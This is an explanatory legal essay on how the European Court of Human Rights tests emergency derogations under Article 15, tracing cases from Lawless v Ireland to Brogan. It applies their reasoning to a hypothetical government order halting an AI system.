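# Necessity and proportionality tests for emergency measures under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and their application to an AI halt order

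## What Article 15 permits and the order in which courts test it

The European Convention on Human Rights is a 1950 treaty that binds the forty-six members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. People and companies who think a State has broken the Convention can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court), usually after the national courts have turned them down. Most Convention rights allow some limits for public safety even in normal times. Article 15 goes further and lets a State formally suspend some of its Convention duties for a time during a war or a comparable emergency. This is called a derogation.

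Governments have derogated from the Convention over insurgencies, terrorist attacks, an attempted coup, a pandemic and, in 2026, a damaged power line. Suppose officials had some evidence, short of certainty, that an AI system was about to cause a national disaster, and ordered its operators to stop running it (a halt order). No court has ruled on such an order, so human rights law's limits on what the government could shut down, and for how long, have to be inferred from the Convention's text and from cases about bombings, detention and curfews.

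### The conditions and the rights no State may suspend

Under Article 15(1), a derogation is valid only if it meets three conditions. First, there must be a "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation" (the emergency test). Since 1961, the European Court of Human Rights has understood this as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. Second, the State's measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires (strict necessity). Third, they must not conflict with the State's other obligations under international law. The Court's *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) sets out these conditions. It is a digest of the case law by the Registry, the Court's permanent staff, and does not bind the judges. The case law has been fairly stable recently. The Court's page *Article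 15* (2026) lists an edition dated 31 August 2026, but the newest judgment it names as chosen for the updates is from May 2024.

The condition about international law has caused governments the least trouble. It matters mainly because most States in Europe have also joined a United Nations treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose emergency clause requires an official proclamation. In *Brannigan and McBride v United Kingdom* (1993), two men whom the police had held in Northern Ireland argued that Britain had never made one. The Court held that the Home Secretary's statement to the House of Commons was sufficient. The condition constrains governments more when a specific treaty rule forbids what they did. In *Aydın Sefa Akay v Türkiye* (2024), the authorities had detained a judge of a UN tribunal who held diplomatic immunity, and the Court held that the derogation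 did not excuse the detention.

Article 15(2) allows no derogation, whatever the emergency, from the right to life (except for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war), the prohibition of torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, the prohibition of slavery and servitude, or the rule that there is no punishment without law. *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022), a factsheet by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, lists two further non-derogable protections from later protocols: the abolition of the death penalty and the right not to be tried or punished twice for the same offence.

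Most of that list has little bearing on a decision to turn off a computer, but the rule against punishment without law is relevant. A government could penalize a company for disobeying a halt order. But it presumably could not punish the company for having run the system the week before if no law forbade it then, and no derogation would change this.

### The ordinary article comes first

The European Court of Human Rights first asks whether the article that guarantees the right in question already allows what the State did. It asks whether the derogation was valid only if that article does not. The Court followed this order in *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978), and *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009).

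A State does not admit to breaking the Convention by derogating from it. Governments normally say only that their measures "may" involve a derogation, so a court still has to decide whether they do.

Take a company that receives an order to shut down a chatbot with millions of users, and suppose it complains under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The steps would run roughly like this:

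1. Does Article 10 itself permit the order? If so, the government wins, and nobody has to decide whether the life of the nation was in danger.
2. If not, did the State give official notice of a derogation that covers the order?
3. Was there an emergency within the meaning of Article 15?
4. Did the situation strictly require this order?
5. Did the order conflict with the State's other international obligations?

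The government loses if the answer is "no" at the second, third or fourth step, or "yes" at the fifth. The Court does not have to go through every step. In *Dareskizb Ltd v Armenia* (2021) it stopped after finding that there was no emergency, and in *Khlebik v Ukraine* (2017) it did not examine the derogation because neither side had asked it to.

A government can therefore give notice of a derogation as a precaution. The derogation is its only remaining defence if the court finds the measure unlawful under the ordinary article, and does not harm its case if the court finds the measure lawful.

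### Strict necessity and the everyday test

The kind of right determines how much the first step settles. Freedom of expression is a qualified right, which means the Convention lets States restrict it in ordinary times for listed aims such as public safety or the prevention of crime. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of those aims and be "necessary in a democratic society", which the Court takes to mean that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate. Assessing proportionality involves weighing the measure's aim, how well it serves that aim, whether a milder measure would have been enough, and how much harm it does.

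In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a case about the seizure of a schoolbook, the Court held that "necessary" in the ordinary necessity test means more than useful or reasonable but less than indispensable. It cited Article 15 as an example of stronger language, since a derogating measure is lawful only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation".

What this stronger language adds in practice is a longer set of questions. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide sur l’article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l’homme* (2025), the judges consider which rights the derogation affects, what led to the emergency and how long it has lasted. They then look at such matters as:

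- whether ordinary laws would have been enough to meet the danger;
- whether the measure was a genuine response to the emergency, and whether officials used it for the purpose they had declared;
- whether the government can connect the particular case to the emergency;
- whether the measure had safeguards, above all some form of control by a court;
- whether the authorities softened it as time went on;
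- whether it was proportionate and free of unjustified discrimination.

Proportionality is therefore part of both strict necessity and the everyday test. How, then, could an order that has just failed the everyday test for being disproportionate pass a stricter one?

It is hard to see how Article 15 could save a restriction on a qualified right that has failed the ordinary proportionality test, because that test already takes the emergency into account. A grave danger makes a severe restriction easier to justify. Derogation has mattered most for rights that do not allow this kind of balancing. Article 5, the right to liberty, contains a closed list of grounds for detention, and detention without charge to prevent future violence is not on it. A State that wants to detain people this way has to derogate, however proportionate the detention might be, and much of the leading case law concerns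 such detention. An AI company would more likely complain about its property or its freedom of expression, where the Convention already allows balancing. A court might therefore resolve much of the dispute over a halt order before it reached Article 15.

### The margin of appreciation

Although Article 15 is strictly worded, the Strasbourg Court leaves national authorities what it calls a wide margin of appreciation, meaning latitude in judging the facts and choosing the measures. In *Ireland v United Kingdom* the Court explained that governments, through their "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment", are in principle better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and how far it is necessary to go to overcome it.

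This latitude is limited because the Court keeps the power to decide, on the facts of each complaint, whether a State went further than the crisis strictly required. The strictness of that test is in tension with the Court's deference in applying it, and in much of the case law since 1961 the Court has tried to settle how much deference each question warrants. The Court defers because governments know more than judges about the danger. That rationale could be open to argument in an AI emergency, since the company that built the system may know more than either.

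### Notice to Strasbourg

Article 15(3) requires a State that derogates to keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe "fully informed" of its measures and the reasons for them, and to report when they end. This makes the derogation public. A 1956 resolution also requires the Secretary General to pass every notice on to the other States as soon as possible, which alerts them to the derogation. Those States can bring cases of their own. The Council of Europe (2015) cited the resolution in its covering note when it circulated Ukraine's notice of June 2015.

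Notice may follow the measure, and Article 15 sets no deadline. The time limits come from cases:

| Case | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lawless v Ireland* (1961) | twelve days | prompt enough |
| *Greece v United Kingdom* (1958) | three months | too long |
| The *Greek case* (1969) | four months | too long |

The Court decided *Lawless*, but the two findings of excessive delay came from the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before or instead of the Court until the late 1990s. In *Greece v United Kingdom*, about British emergency rule in Cyprus, the Commission did not accept administrative delays arising from the alleged emergency as an excuse for the three months. The cases do not settle whether a delay between twelve days and three months is acceptable, but in recent practice the delay has been well under twelve days. Ukraine introduced martial law on 24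 February 2022, and the Council of Europe (2022) had sent Ukraine's notice to the member States by 2 March. A government that had to halt an AI system within hours could therefore act at once and notify the Council of Europe the following week.

A State usually gives notice of a derogation by letter, with copies of the emergency laws and an explanation of their purpose. In the *Greek case*, the military government failed to send all the texts, and the Commission found that it had not met its duty to notify. A State need not always name the articles it is suspending. The Court has accepted notices that omitted them when no party objected, although it can examine whether a notice is adequate on its own initiative.

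The contents of the derogation notice can bind the State later. In *Sakık and Others v Turkey* (1997) the Court refused to apply a derogation to measures outside the territory it covered. In *Domenjoud v France* (2024) the Court found no convincing link between one of the two applicants' house curfew and France's declared purpose of preventing further terrorist attacks. Similarly, a notice limited to one AI model or one kind of attack might not cover a wider halt order.

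Article 15 does not apply without an official and public notice. The Commission took this view in *Cyprus v Turkey* in 1983. A measure taken without such notice is not unlawful for that reason alone, but the State has to defend it under the ordinary articles.

The State's duty continues after it sends the letter. In *Brannigan and McBride* the Court read into Article 15(3) a requirement to keep the need for emergency measures under permanent review. In *Baş v Turkey* (2020) it added that judges must apply the strict necessity test more stringently as an emergency loses intensity, even if the emergency is not yet over. After a State withdraws its derogation, the ordinary articles apply in full to its later actions, though the Court may still consider the background.

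### Derogations in force at the end of 2026

The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet names sixteen States that had derogated at some point by February 2022. As of December 2026, Ukraine's is the clear case of a derogation still in force. It dates from 2015 and has rested on martial law since the full-scale Russian invasion in 2022. Parliament now renews martial law for 90 days at a time, and in late October 2026 extended it to 29 January 2027, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Рада продлила военное положение и мобилизацию еще на 90 дней* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

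Ukraine updated its derogation twenty times between 2015 and April 2024, and the last of these updates shortened the list of restrictions, according to its foreign ministry, quoted in Ukrinform's *MFA clarifies what it means to derogate from obligations*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* records that by January 2025 Ukraine's notices covered four articles of the Convention, those on liberty, fair trial, private life and effective remedies. Ukraine sends parallel notices under the UN Covenant, and the one in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2026) covers the 90 days from 2 August.

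Moldova derogated more briefly. Russian attacks in Ukraine had knocked out a line that carries up to 70% of Moldova's electricity needs, as Reuters' *Moldova parliament votes to end energy state of emergency* (2026) reported, and parliament declared a 60-day emergency from 25 March. Moldova notified Strasbourg on 1 April. The emergency ended early, on 25 April, according to the Government of Moldova's *Moldovan parliament votes on ending of emergency state*. As of 12 May, the Dutch Treaty Database showed no notice that the derogation had ended. The notice may just be late, since Moldova took until 11 April 2024 to report that an earlier emergency had ended on 30 December 2023.

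Moldova's 2026 notice is perhaps the nearest thing in recent practice to a halt order. The danger was an infrastructure failure, and the listed powers included making certain businesses limit the goods and services they supply. However, a notice is not valid just because a State gave it, and the Strasbourg Court has not ruled on this one.

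## 1950 to 1961: the drafting of the clause and Lawless v Ireland

### A clause borrowed from the United Nations

The governments that wrote the Convention took Article 15, with few changes, from the emergency clause that the United Nations was drafting for what became the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. El Zeidy, in *The ECHR and States of Emergency* (2003), dates the main text of that clause to June 1949. In June 1950 a Conference of Senior Officials submitted a single draft of the European Convention, in which the derogation clause already had its final wording.

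The UN drafters had debated whether the covenant needed such a clause, since it already let States limit some rights for reasons such as national security and public order. The prevailing view was that those terms would give too little legal guidance in a major emergency. In 1949 the World Jewish Congress, a non-governmental organisation, also raised the concern that States would use emergencies to get out of their other treaties. Proposals from the United States and Belgium the next year led to the condition about other international obligations.

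In Article 5, the European officials had allowed arrests to prevent a crime, but they warned in their report that this "should not lead to the introduction of a regime of a Police State". To guard against that, they called for strict application of what is now Article 18, which lets a State restrict rights only for the purposes the Convention allows. Eleven years later, Ireland quoted the warning to the Strasbourg Court in defence of detention without trial.

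### The border campaign and the detention of Lawless

That case was *Lawless v Ireland*, the first the European Court of Human Rights decided. It arose from a campaign by the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an armed organisation that wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland. *Case of Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961) records that armed groups attacked several police barracks in Northern Ireland in December 1956, and that a policeman died at the end of the month. In January two of the attackers died in a raid on the barracks at Brookeborough, and police in the Republic arrested twelve others who had fled back over the border. The Irish Prime Minister appealed in a broadcast for the attacks to stop, but six days later the IRA raided an explosives store in County Dublin.

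Explosions damaged the Dublin to Belfast railway in April 1957. On the night of 3 July, attackers ambushed a Northern Ireland police patrol near the border, killing one officer and injuring another. The ambush came eight days before the annual Orange processions, Protestant marches that had often strained public order.

On 5 July the Irish government published a proclamation that brought a power of detention without trial into force from 8 July. The power came from a 1940 amendment to the Offences against the State Act 1939. Parliament had passed the amendment after the High Court found a detention under the original Act illegal and the government released everyone detained under it. The amendment allowed a minister to order the detention of anyone who, in the minister's opinion, was engaged in activities that endangered public order or the security of the State.

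Gerard Lawless was a builder's labourer from Dublin, born in 1936. By his own account he had joined the IRA in January 1956, left it that June and left a splinter group in December. The authorities had already prosecuted him twice in the ordinary courts. In September 1956 the police found him and three other men in a disused barn with a sub-machine-gun, six army rifles and 400 magazines, but the men went free because the prosecution had not conclusively shown that they had no firearm certificate. In May 1957 the police found him carrying a sketch map for an attack on frontier posts. He served a month in prison for possessing incriminating documents, but the court acquitted him of belonging to an unlawful organisation.

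On 11 July 1957 a security officer arrested Lawless as he was about to board a ship for England. Two days later, on a minister's order, the authorities moved him to a military prison and soon afterwards to an internment camp, where they held him with some 120 others. He stayed in detention, without charge or trial, until 11 December.

The Irish Supreme Court rejected Lawless's challenge. It held that it had no power to question the minister's opinion and could not apply the Convention because Parliament had not made it part of Irish law. In November 1957 Lawless complained to the European Commission of Human Rights. The Commission adopted its report in December 1959 and referred the case to the European Court of Human Rights in April 1960, according to the Court's preliminary judgment of November 1960.

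### Why Article 5 did not cover the detention

Ireland's first defence was that Lawless had forfeited the Convention's protection. Under Article 17, nothing in the Convention gives anyone a right to destroy the rights of others, and the government argued that an IRA member could not rely on a treaty whose values he was attacking. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected this defence because Lawless was seeking the protection against arbitrary detention that the Convention gives to everybody, not using the Convention to justify violence.

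Ireland's next defence concerned the wording of Article 5(1)(c), which permits an arrest "for the purpose of bringing him before the competent legal authority", either on suspicion of an offence or when it is reasonably considered necessary to prevent one. Ireland argued that the requirement to bring the person before a judge applied only to people suspected of a past offence, so the State could hold people preventively without taking them to court. It cited the drafters' warning about a Police State, arguing that because they had named strict application of the improper-purpose rule as the safeguard, they could not have meant to require a judge as well.

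The Court found the text clear enough to decide the question without consulting the drafting history. It held that a preventive arrest also had to be for the purpose of bringing the person before a judge, and Ireland had not brought Lawless before one. The Court added that, on Ireland's reading, the executive could detain anyone it suspected of a criminal intention for an unlimited time without breaching the Convention.

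Lawless also argued under Article 7, the rule against punishment without law, that the State was in effect punishing him for things he had done before the 1940 Act came into force. The Court rejected this argument because his detention was purely preventive and did not follow from any finding of guilt. The same reasoning would probably apply to a halt order issued only to prevent harm.

His detention was therefore contrary to Article 5, and the case turned on the derogation.

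### What the Court meant by a threat to the life of the nation

Ireland had told the Commission that nobody in Strasbourg could review a government's good-faith judgment on whether an emergency existed. The Court held that it was for the judges to decide whether a State had met the conditions of Article 15. In paragraph 28 it defined a public emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency" that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community of which the State is composed". Later cases start from this definition.

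Nine members of the Commission had adopted a similar definition in 1959, which El Zeidy quotes, and Georges Maridakis, one of the Court's seven judges, offered another in a separate opinion. The English and French versions of the Court's definition also differ, and the judgment states that the French text is the authentic one.

| Definition | Kind of situation | Who is affected | What is at risk |
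|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 1959 | exceptional and imminent danger or crisis | the general public, "as distinct from particular groups" | the organised life of the community |
| Court, English text | exceptional crisis or emergency | the whole population | the organised life of the community |
| Court, French text | crisis, or exceptional and imminent danger | the whole population | the organised life of the community |
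| Judge Maridakis | "quite exceptional situation" | not specified | the normal operation of public policy, at home or in relations with foreign powers |

The word "exceptional" rules out ordinary crime and disorder, however serious. The requirement that the emergency affect the whole population is harder to interpret. Most of the shooting and bombing in 1956 and 1957 took place in Northern Ireland, outside the derogating State, and the activity in the Republic was mainly preparation. The Court did not explain how this affected everyone in the Republic. It seems to have accepted that a danger can affect the whole population without putting each person at physical risk.

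The reference to organised life supports the same reading. The emergency must threaten the community's ability to function as a State, so a court applying the definition would not simply count likely deaths. A threat is enough, even if no breakdown has begun.

The English definition requires an exceptional danger but does not expressly require an imminent one, so on its own it might seem to cover a distant danger. The French text refers to *danger exceptionnel et imminent*, and the Commission later made imminence an express condition. The difference between the two versions matters less than it might, because the phrase "imminent danger to the nation" also appears in the next paragraph of the English text.

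The Court held that the Irish government had "reasonably deduced" the emergency from three facts:

1. A secret army existed in the Republic, was engaged in unconstitutional activities and used violence to attain its ends.
2. This army also operated outside the Republic, which seriously jeopardised relations with the United Kingdom.
3. Terrorist activity had increased steadily and alarmingly from the autumn of 1956 and throughout the first half of 1957.

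"Reasonably deduced" is a lenient standard, since it requires only that a sensible government could have drawn that conclusion from the facts, not that the judges drew it themselves. El Zeidy observes that the Court was applying the margin of appreciation without using the term.

In paragraph 29, the Court accepted the fact least helpful to Ireland's case, that the government had kept public institutions working "more or less normally" using ordinary legislation. The decisive factor was the ambush in early July, so soon before the processions of the 12th. The Court mentioned no evidence that the IRA had planned anything for that day. It inferred an imminent danger from rising violence, a recent killing and a date associated with unrest.

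Felix Ermacora, who dissented in the Commission, thought this was not enough. According to El Zeidy, he held that emergency measures are not legitimate while the organs of the State are functioning normally and there is no great threat to the organised life of the nation. His view would confine derogation to crises that have already started to disable the State. The Court let a government act earlier. That makes sense if the emergency power is meant to prevent the breakdown, but it leaves judges with less to check, because they have to assess a forecast.

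Even the third fact was open to some doubt. Maridakis agreed with the result but wrote that IRA activity was "on the wane" in July 1957. He attributed the lull to deliberate IRA policy and said the government could judge the danger by the organisation's past. Such an argument is difficult to disprove, since both an increase and a decrease in attacks would count as evidence of an emergency.

The Court also considered only whether an emergency existed in July, when the government issued its proclamation. The Commission had asked it to decide whether an emergency lasted from 13 July to 11 December. The Court upheld the detention for that whole period without examining whether the danger was still as great in the autumn, after the processions had passed.

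### Why milder measures would not do

After accepting that there was an emergency, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether detention without trial was strictly necessary. Lawless argued that it was disproportionate even in an emergency. The Court considered four alternatives: prosecution in the ordinary courts, special criminal courts under the 1939 Act, military courts, and sealing the border with Northern Ireland.

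The Court considered the three kinds of court together, finding that ordinary law had "proved unable to check the growing danger" and that special or military courts could not have restored order either. Evidence was hard to gather because the groups were secret and organised on military lines, and the population feared them. They also carried out most of their operations in Northern Ireland and did little in the Republic beyond preparing raids, so the Irish police had less to find. A different court would presumably have faced the same lack of witnesses.

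This reasoning is stronger for the ordinary courts than for the special and military courts. Ireland could point to months of rising violence under the ordinary law. Lawless's acquittal after the discovery in the barn also shows how a prosecution could fail, although the Court did not cite it on this point. The judges were only predicting how special and military courts would perform. They gave no figures on failed prosecutions and did not consider whether such courts could have worked with looser rules of evidence or better protection for witnesses.

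The Court rejected the border closure for a different reason. It held that closure would have had "extremely serious repercussions on the population as a whole", beyond what the emergency required, without saying that it would have failed to stop the raids.

Closing the border would have been far milder for Lawless than five months in a camp, but for the many people who lived near the border or crossed it, closure would have been much worse than the detention of about 120 suspects. The Court counted the burden on everyone else as well as on the applicant, so strict necessity in *Lawless* did not require the measure that was mildest for him. It preferred a severe measure against a few suspects to a broad one that affected the whole country. The passage is also relevant to the breadth of a halt order.

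A weakness of the comparison is that the Court considered only a complete sealing of the border, not partial measures such as closing some crossings or searching vehicles at others. It also did not estimate how many of the people in the camp had been involved in raids.

### The safeguards

After dealing with the alternatives, the Court said only that detention appeared to be "a measure required by the circumstances". It used the full wording of Article 15, "strictly required", a paragraph later, and only for detention "subject to the above-mentioned safeguards". The judges therefore treated the safeguards as part of what made detention necessary.

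The Court relied on three safeguards. The first was Parliament, which received regular and precise details of how ministers were using the Act and could annul the proclamation at any time by a simple resolution. The second was the Detention Commission, an Irish body unconnected with the Commission in Strasbourg, made up of an army officer and two judges. Any detainee could apply to it, the government had to release a detainee if it found no reasonable grounds for continuing to hold them, and the ordinary courts could compel it to do its work. The third was the government's public promise to free any detainee who undertook to obey the law and keep out of illegal activity. The Court held that a promise given publicly in a democratic country such as Ireland was legally binding on the government.

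In Lawless's case these controls worked slowly. He applied to the Detention Commission on 8 September 1957. It first sat on the 17th, adjourned on the 20th to await the outcome of his case in the Irish courts, and did not resume until 6 December. On 10 December he promised before the Commission to take no part in activities illegal under the Acts, and because of that undertaking the minister released him the next day. Nobody independent of the government had yet ruled on whether the minister's suspicion was well founded, and the Irish Supreme Court had described the Commission's proceedings as an administrative enquiry.

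In August the government had asked Lawless to promise in writing to "respect the Constitution and laws of Ireland", but he did not give the undertaking until later. In evidence printed in the European Court of Human Rights' *"Lawless" case*, a volume of documents from the proceedings, he explained that he took "respect" to mean "love, honour and obey", and that he had religious objections to one article of the Constitution. He said he would have agreed to observe the law. The Irish Attorney-General answered that Lawless had never mentioned these objections at the time, and that the authorities would doubtless have met them.

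His representative, Mr MacBride, made the more basic complaint that no Irish law required anyone to sign a promise in order to be free. He cited American cases on whether the Secretary of State could require passport applicants to swear they were not Communists. He argued that a government that could not make a passport depend on such a statement certainly could not make liberty depend on one.

The Court did not address that argument. It noted that the government had later softened the wording of the undertaking, and counted the offer in Ireland's favour. Maridakis, who did address the argument, saw the undertaking as a reminder of the loyalty every citizen owes the State. He thought it would have breached freedom of expression only if Ireland had made Lawless renounce his political beliefs.

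Finally, the Court considered how the government had used the power against Lawless himself. In paragraph 38 it found nothing to show that ministers had detained him for some other purpose or had gone further than the situation required. It relied on the European Commission's view that his associates, his conviction over the documents and other circumstances raised "the gravest suspicion" that he was still involved with the IRA. A State therefore had to justify both the emergency law and its use in each case, although suspicion was enough to justify its use.

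### The disagreement behind a unanimous judgment

The judges agreed on every point of the outcome, but the Commission had found no breach by only eight votes to six, according to *Das erste Urteil des Europäischen Gerichtshofs für Menschenrechte* (Matthies, 1961).

The split was partly over the meaning of "strictly required". According to El Zeidy, some members wanted an objective test. They would have examined each measure separately and found a violation wherever the government could have used one less harmful to individual rights. The majority took a less demanding approach, which left the government a wide margin of appreciation in choosing its measures.

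Maridakis went further than his colleagues in the State's favour. He began from the Roman maxim that the safety of the State is the supreme law, and wrote that nobody can ask a State to forgo emergency measures in a "life and death struggle". Because he found the derogation valid, he saw no reason to decide whether the detention had breached Article 5. The Court had decided that question before turning to the derogation.

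Critics of the judgment have adopted the minority's position. El Zeidy reports their complaint that Ireland faced only a threat to public order and could have met it with measures less harmful to individual rights. The critics also feared that the decision would lead governments to believe that internment works better than special courts, and that they could intern people in lesser crises if they added safeguards.

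El Zeidy defends the outcome mainly on political grounds. The Convention had been in force for only eight years, not all European States had joined it or accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and a severe ruling might have driven some of them out. He adds that a government under threat would suspend rights whatever the Court decided, and that safeguards under international supervision were better than none. This may well explain the judges' caution, but it does not answer the minority's question of whether special courts could have been enough. The caution also mattered beyond Ireland, because later courts took their definition of an emergency from this judgment.

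## 1967 to 1996: imminence, deference and safeguards

In *Lawless*, the Strasbourg Court asked only whether a government could reasonably have concluded that it faced an emergency. Eight years later, the European Commission of Human Rights examined a government's claim of emergency much more closely and rejected it. In the cases that followed, the Court mostly let governments decide whether an emergency existed and paid more attention to how they treated detainees.

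### The Greek coup and the four characteristics of an emergency

On 21 April 1967, five weeks before a parliamentary election, a group of army officers later known as the colonels overthrew the government of Greece. They suspended ten articles of the constitution and set up special courts martial, and on 3 May they notified the Council of Europe of a derogation. In September Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the Commission, alleging that the regime had banned political parties, censored the press and imprisoned thousands of people without bringing them before a judge.

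The Greek colonels argued that the Commission had no power to examine the acts of a revolutionary government. The European Commission of Human Rights' *The Greek Case* (1969), a report by the Sub-Commission that took the evidence, rejects that argument. A government that has seized power by force may derogate and rely on events from before it took over, but it must meet the same conditions as any other government.

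In its final report of November 1969, the full Commission built on the definition in *Lawless* and listed four characteristics of a public emergency threatening the life of the nation:

1. The danger must already exist or be imminent.
2. The whole nation must feel its effects.
3. It must put the community's organised life at risk.
4. It must be exceptional, in that the restrictions the Convention allows in normal times for public safety, health and order are "plainly inadequate".

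Imminence was now an express condition, though the Court relaxed it in 2009.

The requirement that normal measures be plainly inadequate was a bigger change. A government can fail it even when the danger is real. The Convention already lets States ban a march or restrict a newspaper to keep public order, and if such measures would be enough, there is no emergency under Article 15. In *Lawless*, the Court had considered whether ordinary law was adequate mainly under strict necessity, after accepting that an emergency existed. The Commission made this question part of the emergency test as well.

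### The colonels' evidence

According to the encyclopedia article *Greek case*, the Commission held that Greece's military government had to prove that an emergency existed. This left the government less latitude than Ireland had been allowed, and the four complaining States did not have to prove that there was no emergency.

The Greek government cited a Communist plan to seize power, a breakdown of constitutional government and a breakdown of public order. The Sub-Commission heard thirty witnesses, including three former prime ministers and several generals, on the Communist danger alone. It distinguished what the Communists and their allies planned from what they were able to carry out.

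The Commission found no sign in the government's documents that anyone expected an armed takeover. One of them, a "General Plan of Action" dated six days before the coup, called for armed "shock groups", but only if the Right lost the election and refused to hand over power. The government attributed the plan to a retired general and a law professor, Phedon Vegleris. Vegleris testified that he had never seen the full text before.

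The evidence of weapons was slight. The government filed four reports of arms caches, two of them from November 1967, months after the coup. The largest find included more than 120 rifles, but the government's summary left out that they were in "a state of semi-destruction". It also left out that the police had described two men arrested over another find as "nationalists". Panayotis Kanellopoulos, the Prime Minister whom the colonels had overthrown, testified that nobody could organise an armed revolt with 100, 200 or even 2,000 weapons.

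The government also claimed that Communists had marked the doors of army officers' houses so that they could "neutralise" the officers when the time came. General Anghelis, the head of the armed forces under the colonels, was not sure whether Communists or a company selling detergent had made the marks, though he said that plans to murder officers were known. General Tsolakas, a former chief of the general staff, had heard of the plan and considered it a joke. He said the army could have dealt with the Communists in a few hours, and that the colonels had proved this by using the army's existing plan to arrest all the dangerous ones in a single night.

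Some testimony was more favourable to the government. General Papageorgopoulos, a former head of the intelligence service, did not think the Communists had enough weapons to fight an army unit. But he doubted that conscripts would have obeyed an order to fire on a crowd of 100,000 in Athens, even if the crowd was unarmed.

The evidence of a constitutional crisis was no stronger. The government produced a letter that supposedly linked Georgios Papandreou, a former prime minister, and his son Andreas to a conspiracy of officers. An Athens tribunal had found the letter to be a forgery before the government submitted it. The government also accused Andreas Papandreou of planning to swear in a cabinet without the King. He replied that he had only been contrasting Greek and Danish practice, and the Sub-Commission found the evidence of what he had said "disputed and confused". It did accept that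 many Greeks were anxious about their political institutions. But all the parties were preparing for the election in the normal way, and the main left-wing party's share of the vote had fallen from 24.4% in 1958 to 11.8% in 1964.

The government cited daily strikes and street violence as threats to public order, including a clash with building workers in Athens on 12 April in which it said 85 people were injured. Official reports covered five demonstrations in Athens that month, two of which turned violent. Georgios Rallis, the minister responsible for the police before the coup, had expected trouble at a rally in Salonica on 23 April. He had told the police to be careful and asked for the army to be on alert, but he regarded such trouble as more or less normal in Greece.

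The ousted ministers had an obvious interest in testifying that they had been in control. But senior officers agreed with them about the weapons, and the ease of the arrests after the coup also supported their testimony. The Commission found, by ten votes to five, that there had been no emergency on the day of the coup or later. Some of the five dissenters accepted the government's account of the danger.

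The colonels' case was weaker than Ireland's in that they relied mostly on what their opponents might do, while Ireland could point to a recent killing, a secret army and months of rising violence. Officials who suspected an AI catastrophe could be in a similar position to the colonels if they had evidence that a system was capable of serious harm but none that the harm was imminent.

It is hard to say how much the nature of the regime affected the result. The colonels had cancelled an election and claimed there was an emergency, which the elected politicians they had removed denied. The Commission might have put more trust in a government that answered to a parliament.

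Six weeks after the Commission's report, Greece gave notice of its withdrawal from the Convention, which ceased to bind it in June 1970. El Zeidy defends the caution of *Lawless* partly on the ground that a severe ruling might drive States out of the Convention, and Greece did leave.

### Ireland v United Kingdom and the wide margin

The next major case concerned an emergency that nobody denied. From August 1971, the British authorities arrested and interned people in Northern Ireland without trial in response to violence by the IRA and other armed groups. Ireland complained, and in 1978 the case became the first between two States to reach a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, according to the Court's *The ECHR and Ireland in facts and figures*.

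The Court found that British interrogators had subjected some detainees to inhuman and degrading treatment. They had used five techniques: hooding, continuous noise, forced standing against a wall, sleep deprivation, and deprivation of food and drink. The derogation was no defence because Article 3 is non-derogable.

The United Kingdom won on detention. Its practice from August 1971 to March 1975 conflicted with several paragraphs of Article 5, but the Court held by sixteen votes to one that the practice had not been shown to exceed what the situation strictly required (operative part of the judgment, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria).

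The wide margin of appreciation comes from paragraph 207 of Ireland v. the United Kingdom (1978). That paragraph leaves each State to decide "in the first place" both whether an emergency threatens the life of the nation and how far it is necessary to go to overcome it.

The Court did not need the first half of this principle to decide the case. According to the guide by the European Court of Human Rights, the parties to the cases on Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey did not dispute that there was an emergency, whereas those in the *Greek case* disputed it in detail. The Court's acceptance of the undisputed emergencies is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a well-argued challenge.

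Ireland argued that internment had failed to stop the violence and had even increased it. In paragraph 214 the Court judged the measures by the "conditions and circumstances reigning" when the authorities first took them and later applied them, not by their results.

This rule is fair to governments, which have to act before they know how things will turn out. A halt order would presumably not be unlawful just because it later proved unnecessary. But the words "and subsequently applied" limit this protection. Once officials learn that a measure is failing, or that the danger was smaller than they thought, that knowledge becomes part of the circumstances in which they continue to apply it.

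The British government had also improved its procedures. At first a detainee could go only to an advisory committee, which was not a court. From November 1972 commissioners reviewed the detention orders, and detainees could appeal to a tribunal. This raised the question of whether the harsher rules of 1971 had ever been strictly required, since the government later managed without them.

The Court held that the first measures were not unlawful merely because they lacked the later safeguards, though it would have been desirable to have those safeguards earlier. It wrote that a State in an emergency would be "rendered defenceless if it were required to accomplish everything at once", and that Article 15 must leave room for "progressive adaptations". If courts treated every improvement as an admission that the earlier rules had been unlawful, governments would be reluctant to improve their rules.

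The Court also accepted that a crisis in one region can threaten the life of the nation. It described the terrorism as a "particularly far-reaching and acute danger" to the territorial integrity of the United Kingdom, the institutions of Northern Ireland's six counties and the lives of the people there. Only the first of these concerned the whole country. The Court's standard was looser than the Commission's in the *Greek case*, which required the effects to involve the whole nation. The Court applied its looser standard again in 1996, to south-east Turkey.

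### Up to seven days without a judge

The United Kingdom withdrew its Northern Ireland derogation in August 1984 but kept a law that allowed the police to hold a terrorist suspect for 48 hours, and for up to five more days with a minister's permission. Article 5(3) requires the authorities to bring anyone they arrest on suspicion of an offence "promptly" before a judge. In *Brogan and Others v United Kingdom* (1988), four men complained that the police had held them for between four and nearly seven days without bringing them before a judge.

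The Court ruled for all four. It accepted that terrorism justified somewhat longer detention than usual, but even the shortest period, four days and six hours, was too long to count as prompt. Because the United Kingdom had withdrawn its derogation, it had no further defence.

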